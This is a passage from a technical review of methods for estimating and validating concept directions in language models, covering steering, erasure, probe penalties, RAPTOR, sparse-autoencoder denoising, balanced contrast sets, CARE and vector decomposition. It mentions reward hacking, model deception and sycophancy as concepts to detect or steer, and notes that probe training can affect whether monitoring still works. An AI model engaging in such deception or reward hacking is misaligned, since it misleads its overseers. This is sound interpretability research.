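Testing on data that wasn't used to choose the settings matters for side effects too. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose a layer and strength for seven behaviours in four models, subject to a limit on lost accuracy in three general benchmarks, then tested those fixed settings on new questions. The effects on behaviour mostly held up, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. But only 37.5% of the settings chosen under a limit of one percentage point passed both the behaviour and the accuracy tests, compared with 72.7% under a limit of three points.

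Some of the failures under the stricter limit may be due to chance, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. With 1,500 questions, if steering changed 5% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the interval would extend 1.1 points below the estimate. A harmless setting would then usually fail, so testing against a limit that strict requires more questions.

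### Tests of erasure

Random directions are an even weaker control for erasure. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), deleting a concept direction reduced the separation between two classes by an average of 66.3%, while deleting a random direction reduced it by about 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is 0.02% when *d* is 4,096. The vector from eight stories per side, 49° from its target, would remove only 43% of the concept's variance but still pass this test easily.

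Fitting a new probe after the deletion is much more informative. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested small models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In some models, the deletion also sharply reduced task performance, which could have been mistaken for evidence that it had removed the information.

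Jiang then deleted directions until linear probes failed, and compared the effect with deleting the same number of random directions. The targeted deletions reduced two pretrained models' relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 3%. The comparison controls for the number of dimensions deleted but not for damage to correlated features, which random directions mostly miss. This limitation matters less in Jiang's tasks, where the deleted information was also the correct answer, than it would in a test of whether a model uses gender to predict a profession.

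Kumar and colleagues recommend testing for that kind of damage with their frozen-classifier experiment. An erasure should not change the accuracy of a classifier that never used the concept. Repeated probe deletion failed this test badly, as described earlier. But an erasure that does nothing would pass, so the test is useful only alongside a newly fitted probe.

Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score compares a classifier's accuracy with a clean classifier's on examples that break the usual correlation. A high score can result from reliance on the concept or from general damage to the classifier. Suppose contradictions usually contain negation words, and a clean classifier is 90% accurate on the examples that break this pattern. A classifier that relies on negation words might be 60% accurate on them, for a score of 0.33. But an erasure that reduced the classifier to guessing would give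 50% accuracy and a higher score of 0.44, even though the classifier no longer used negation words. Accuracy on examples that follow the pattern distinguishes the two cases, because reliance on the concept keeps it high and general damage lowers it. On their synthetic sentences, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing the concept directly.

### Matching the tests to the intervention

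The spuriousness score also suits probe penalties because it depends on the model's behavior rather than on the probe's output, which training has pushed down. Wu and Tang's count of tampered answers has the same advantage. The table shows how each test applies to the three interventions.

| Test | Error it can expose | Steering | Erasure | Probe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | A fit to chance patterns | Minimum requirement | Minimum requirement | Minimum requirement |
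| Split-half cosine | Sampling error | Predicts the unintended push | Predicts how much of the concept remains | Run before training, since errors enter the weights |
| Control task | Memorised words, templates or speakers | For directions from probes | For directions from probes | For directions from probes |
| Control directions | Confounds that the analyst can name | Compare their effects on behaviour | Compare what each deletion removes | Compare their scores on the model's own answers |
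| New formats, languages and sources | Confounds specific to one source | Compare cosines as well as AUROC | Fit new probes on each source | Repeat during training, as the answers change |
| Random directions | Effects of any intervention of that size | Match the change on unrelated text | Match the number of dimensions | Train once with a random direction |
| Competing concepts and mirrored prompts | A direction broader than its name | Score both concepts in every answer | Check that the neighbouring concept survives | Check neighbouring behaviours after training |
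| Settings chosen on separate data | Results that depend on one layer or strength | Choose the layer, strength and sign | Choose the layer and number of directions | Choose the layer and penalty weight |
| Newly fitted probe | A concept that is still readable | Not needed | Essential | Shows whether monitoring still works |
| Clean model left unchanged | Damage to other features | Check general abilities | Essential | Train where the behaviour earns no reward |
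| Spuriousness score | Continued reliance on the concept | Rarely applicable | Use with overall accuracy | Use with a direct count of the behaviour |

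## Ways to estimate directions better

When a direction fails a split-half test, the analyst needs more examples or a fitting method less sensitive to noise. If it fails on a new source, more examples of the same kind won't help, and the analyst has to change the contrast set or use a fitting method that accounts for each example's source.

### The price of more examples

Language models have made more examples very cheap. Scherbakov and colleagues paid about $500 for their 2,072,000 stories, or $0.48 for the 2,000 stories of one concept pair. By the earlier formula, a typical vector needs about 140 matched pairs of stories for a cosine of 0.99 to its target, which would cost about 7 cents. A concept ten times as noisy would need about 1,400 matched pairs, or 66 cents' worth. (These prices leave out the cost of running the stories through the model under study.)

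At these prices, a more sophisticated estimator is mainly useful when nobody can generate the examples, as with real transcripts of a model deceiving its users. It could also help with very large collections, since 2,000 stories for each of a million concept pairs would cost about $480,000.

### Regularised probes

RAPTOR, the method of Gao and colleagues, is a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights. It first rescales every coordinate of the activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the rescaled activations $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1, it then solves

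$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac1n\sum_i\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Without the penalty, a probe that separates the training examples perfectly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, so there is no finite solution. RAPTOR tries several values of the penalty strength λ, keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, refits the probe, and converts the weights back to the original scale.

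Tuning λ improved both accuracy and stability. Over six models and six datasets, accuracy at the best layer averaged 86.6% with tuning, 83.6% with a fixed penalty and 82.7% with the difference in means. But the difference in means was more stable in the earlier stability test, where it scored 0.99 and RAPTOR's median score was 0.90.

That gap is larger than it looks, because the test's training sets overlapped. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 between vectors from separate data. A score of 0.90 corresponds to only about 0.5, if the shared examples affect a probe's errors as they affect those of a difference in means. An analyst whose main problem is sampling error would therefore do better with the difference in means.

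Strong regularisation normally moves a probe's direction towards the difference in means, but with RAPTOR's rescaling it moves towards a different direction. If the class means differ by $\delta_j$ in coordinate *j*, and that coordinate has standard deviation $s_j$, its weight tends to $\delta_j/s_j^2$. For example, if two coordinates have equal gaps and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the difference in means is (1, 1), but the probe's direction is (1, 0.11), 39° away.

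In one steering experiment, Gao and colleagues used the probe's own formula to choose a steering strength that would bring the probe's probability to an extreme target. The probability reached the target every time, but this follows from the formula and doesn't show how steering affected the text.

A separate test used 100 neutral prompts about films, with three random seeds each. A language model rated the strength of the intended sentiment from 1 to 10 in the 160 of 300 cases where every method produced valid output. The average was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 for a method that averages over several probes and 2.88 for RAPTOR, with nearly equal text quality. The effect is real but small, and the test didn't include the difference in means.

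### Denoising with a sparse autoencoder

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to remove noise from the activations before fitting a direction. They use a sparse autoencoder, which for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features. They compare each feature's average strength in the positive and negative examples, keep the *k* features with the largest gaps, set the others to zero and reconstruct the activations. They also add back the part of each original activation that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce.

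For a difference in means, this procedure is equivalent to subtracting the discarded features from the ordinary vector:

$$v_{\text{denoised}} = v-\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{top }k}\Delta a_j\,d_j,$$

where $\Delta a_j$ is the gap in feature *j* and $d_j$ is its direction. Many small gaps are sampling error, so dropping them can help. But a confound with a large gap is among the features that the method keeps.

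They tested steering towards six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 open-ended questions each. The success rate is the share of answers showing the behaviour with steering, minus the share without it. Averaged over the six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were:

| Features kept | Difference in means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 13.7% |
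| 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 12.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that denoising generally improves both probes and the difference in means, but they compare the best *k* for each behaviour with a single undenoised result. With the same *k* for every behaviour, denoising made the probes worse on average at all four settings. It improved the difference in means at three of the four, by two to four points. Each success rate comes from only 50 questions, so its standard error is several points. On Gemma 2 2B, with three behaviours, only one of the four settings clearly improved the difference in means.

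They also amplified the discarded features, and steering generally got worse. This shows that adding a lot of noise is harmful, but not that the original amount was. There may have been little noise to remove, because they fitted each vector on 290 to 1,000 examples. Even on one of Braun's noisier datasets, that is enough for a cosine of about 0.95 to the target. Denoising might help more with 10 or 20 examples, but they didn't test that or measure how stable the directions were.

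### Matched and balanced contrast sets

Confounds are easiest to remove while writing the examples. For each combination of concept pair, language and genre, Scherbakov and colleagues had a language model write ten setups, each with a protagonist and shared constraints. The model wrote two stories from each setup, one for each side of the concept. For reward hacking, the agent works earnestly towards a goal in one story and exploits the scoring system in the other. Both stories have the same cast and situation, so these largely cancel in the difference.

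Matching controls only for what the model had settled before the stories diverged. If the model tends to give dishonest characters more dialogue, that difference arises after the stories diverge and still affects the vector. Scherbakov and colleagues tested steering only with vectors from matched stories, so their results don't show how much matching improved steering.

A balanced design deals with a suspected confound by including every combination of it and the concept equally often. The stories are balanced in this way across languages, genres and writing models. The earlier honesty example shows what balancing can and can't do. Suppose the analyst has measured length but not hedging, the use of phrases such as "I think", which is more common in the honest answers. The average activations along the honesty, length and hedging directions are:

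| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 2.5, 1) |
| Lie | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2.5, 0) |

In the original collection, 80% of the honest answers are short and 80% of the lies are long. The honest answers average (2, 0.5, 1) and the lies average (0, 2, 0). Their difference is (2, −1.5, 1), which is 42° from the honesty direction. With equal numbers in all four cells, the averages are (2, 1.25, 1) and (0, 1.25, 0), and the difference is (2, 0, 1). The length component cancels exactly, but the hedging component remains, so the difference is still 27° from the honesty direction.

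The analyst doesn't have to throw away answers to balance the cells. Writing H and L for honest answers and lies, and S and G for short and long ones, the analyst can take the difference within each length and average the two:

$$v=\tfrac12\big[(\mu_{HS}-\mu_{LS})+(\mu_{HG}-\mu_{LG})\big].$$

Balancing increases sampling error, because the small cells count as much as the large ones. With 100 answers per side, split 80 to 20, the balanced estimate is about as noisy as an ordinary difference in means from 64 per side. Balancing is also less reliable for a linear probe. The gender probe in the four biographies tilted towards profession even though profession was balanced.

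### CARE: a shared direction with a residual for each environment

In November 2026, Karlekar and colleagues proposed Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE) for data that an analyst can't rebalance, or for concepts that a model encodes differently in different environments. CARE fits one shared direction $w_0$ and one vector $w_z$ for each environment *z*. It removes the shared direction from $w_z$, which leaves a perpendicular residual:

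$$w_z^{\perp}=w_z-(\hat w_0\cdot w_z)\,\hat w_0.$$

A hat means that the vector has been scaled to length 1. CARE computes two scores for an activation *h* from environment *z*:

$$s=\hat w_0\cdot h+b_s,\qquad c=\hat w_0\cdot h+\hat w_z^{\perp}\cdot h+b_c.$$

The shared score *s* doesn't require knowing the environment of a new example, while the combined score *c* does. With ℓ as the ordinary logistic loss and an average over environments in each term, training minimises

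$$\lambda_{\text{joint}}\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell(c,y)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{env}}\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat w_z^{\perp}\cdot h,\,y)\;+\;\lambda_R\,\Omega.$$

The first term trains the shared direction and the residuals to classify correctly together. The second makes each residual predictive on its own, so that it doesn't become useless. The optional penalty Ω encourages the shared score to work equally well everywhere. If $L_z$ is the loss of the shared score in environment *z*, Ω can be:

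- the variance of $L_z$ across environments (V-REx);
- the worst $L_z$ minus the average (a variant of GroupDRO);
- the average squared rate at which $L_z$ changes when all the scores are scaled up or down (IRM).

These penalties come from earlier methods for training classifiers that transfer to new settings. Karlekar and colleagues also tested each of those methods on its own, with a single direction.

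### Accuracy when the environment is misleading

The verb-agreement data were those described earlier, in which relative clauses predicted the subject's number in 95% of training examples. For harmful requests, the environment was whether the request was direct or disguised, for example as role play, and this also predicted the label in 95% of training examples. For toxicity, the environment was the group a statement was about. In training, 65% of statements were about LGBTQ people, while the tests focused more on other groups.

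The accuracies below are for tests that reversed the link between environment and label or, for toxicity, averaged over seven mixtures that each focused on a different group:

| Task and model | Difference in means | Logistic probe | Best invariance method | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 (layer 10) | 6.0% | 19.2% | 22.3% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Verb agreement, Ministral 3B | 6.0% | 7.2% | 9.2% | 79.4% | 6.1% |
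| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | 44.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 43.4% |
| Harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 7B (layer 15) | 22.7% | 37.2% | 40.8% | 51.5% | 47.3% |
| Toxicity, Ministral 3B | 69.4% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 73.2% |

When the tests removed the link instead of reversing it, the shared direction scored 89.7% on verb agreement in Ministral and 86.8% on harmful requests in Gemma. The best invariance method scored 50.7% and 71.4%. In 28 of the 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test, one of CARE's two scores was significantly more accurate than every other method.

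The invariance methods may have failed because they were trained on only a few hundred examples in a space with at least 768 dimensions. An ordinary probe can fit all of those examples, including the rare ones that break the pattern. Its loss is then close to zero in every environment, so the penalties have little to correct.

The combined score can be worse than the shared one because nearly all the training examples in an environment had the same label, so a residual can act as an offset that predicts that label. In Ministral, the combined score was 93.3% accurate on data with the training pattern, 50.0% on data without it and 6.1% on data with it reversed. A rule based only on the environment would score about the same.

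The shared direction also transferred to new data. For toxicity, it was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 pairings of a model layer with a group absent from training. On 400 prompts from a separate safety benchmark, it reached 79.7% in Gemma, compared with 66.5% for the next-best method.

### Interventions with CARE

Karlekar and colleagues also intervened along each direction and compared the probabilities of two continuations, such as "is" and "are". The ratio below is the probability of the original continuation divided by that of its opposite, averaged over the same tests. A ratio less than 1 means the opposite is now the more likely of the two.

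| Task and model | Difference in means | Logistic probe | Best invariance method | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 (layer 10) | 0.31 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 11.2 | 3.71 |
| Verb agreement, Ministral 3B | 0.27 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | 0.044 | 0.81 | 1.46 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 7B (layer 15) | 2.20 | 5.38 | 5.22 | 2.76 | 0.76 |
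| Toxicity, Ministral 3B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

CARE's advantage was smaller for interventions than for detection. One of its two versions had the lowest ratio in 19 of the 30 combinations, and the difference in means had the lowest in the other 11. In GPT-2, the difference in means was only 6% accurate as a detector but changed the verb far more effectively than CARE. The ratio measures only the preference between two continuations, not the side effects of pushing along a confound. For harmful requests and toxicity, judgments of sampled text mostly matched the ratios.

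The comparison also favours the combined version. For harmful requests and toxicity, every method used the same strength per direction, but the combined version pushed along two perpendicular directions, so its total push was 41% larger. The larger push can't explain the whole advantage, because a two-stage probe with the same structure used the same double push and did much worse.

### What CARE needs from environment labels

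In principle, CARE depends on environment labels that track the relevant variation. If dishonest answers contain less hedging in every environment, hedging predicts dishonesty equally well everywhere, so no invariance penalty would remove it from the shared direction.

CARE's shared direction hardly needed correct environment labels for verb agreement. Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped between 2% and 50% of these labels and retrained. At 50%, the labels contain no information about sentence structure. Across these levels, the shared direction in Ministral was between 72.4% and 77.4% accurate on reversed data, compared with 77.6% for clean labels and 7.2% for an ordinary logistic probe. The residuals did change a lot. At 50%, their average similarity to the residuals from clean labels was only 0.24.

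They interpret this as evidence that the shared direction is robust. But it also means information about the environments can't explain most of the improvement over an ordinary probe on this task. The fixed length of CARE's directions may explain it, since it stops the method from lowering its loss by making the weights longer. Their tests of the individual loss terms don't isolate this constraint.

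Those tests also leave the roles of the loss terms unclear. Validation selected a positive weight for the second term in only 4 of the 10 settings. In layer 11 of GPT-2, the first term's selected weight was zero, so no term directly trained the shared direction to classify correctly, yet it was still 89.7% accurate on balanced data. On validation data, the GroupDRO penalty raised the shared direction's average accuracy by about 5 points and V-REx raised it by about 3.5, while IRM lowered it by 13, but none of the penalties reliably improved interventions.

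A useful comparison with the balanced difference in means is missing. This method takes the difference in means within each environment and averages the results, as in the two-by-two example. It needs the same labels as CARE but no training. In the verb data, about 15 of 300 examples on each side broke the pattern, so this estimate would be about as noisy as an ordinary difference in means from 57 examples per side. It would cancel the average effect of sentence structure, so it is probably worth trying before CARE.

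### Splitting a steering vector into components

If the analyst doesn't know which confounds a vector contains, decomposing it may reveal some of them. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for doing this. The method records an activation for every token of the positive and negative answers, pairs each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch, and takes their difference. It then trains a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on these differences. About four features are active at a time, so each difference becomes approximately a sum of a few directions with positive weights.

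They interpret a direction by steering the model with it and asking a language model what changed. They keep directions that are relevant to the positive examples, match their descriptions and don't duplicate one another. For example, contrasting biomedical answers with general ones produced separate directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, disease and research studies.

They judged purity by steering the model on 128 instructions and having a language model name the main concept added to each answer. They then embedded these names and averaged the cosine similarity across all pairs. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in means for biomedical text scored 0.14 to 0.21, while the components averaged 0.33 to 0.46. For a contrast between unsafe and safe answers, the components' average score was higher than that of the difference in means in three of four settings.

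This measure rewards consistency rather than correctness. One of the directions that passed the filter mainly made the model use the word "patients", a narrow habit that could still score well. The filter also favours consistent directions before the purity test begins. When Hiramatsu and colleagues put randomly chosen activation differences through the same filter, those that passed beat the difference in means in five of seven settings. The autoencoder's components beat these random differences in six of the seven, and 36 components passed the filter compared with 13 random differences.

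Singular value decomposition, a simpler method, did about as well on purity and scored higher in five of eight settings. However, it found different concepts, and extracting more directions didn't produce finer ones. Raising the autoencoder's feature count from 16 to 128 increased the number of usable directions from 7 to 33 in the one setting tested. The autoencoder method needs thousands of examples and many calls to a language model, and its components vary somewhat with the random seed.

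Hiramatsu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing one unwanted component from a composite vector. This clearly changed the model's behaviour in the earlier of the two layers they tested, but had little effect in the later one. The analyst still has to decide which components belong to the concept, and any component that the autoencoder does not separate stays in the vector.
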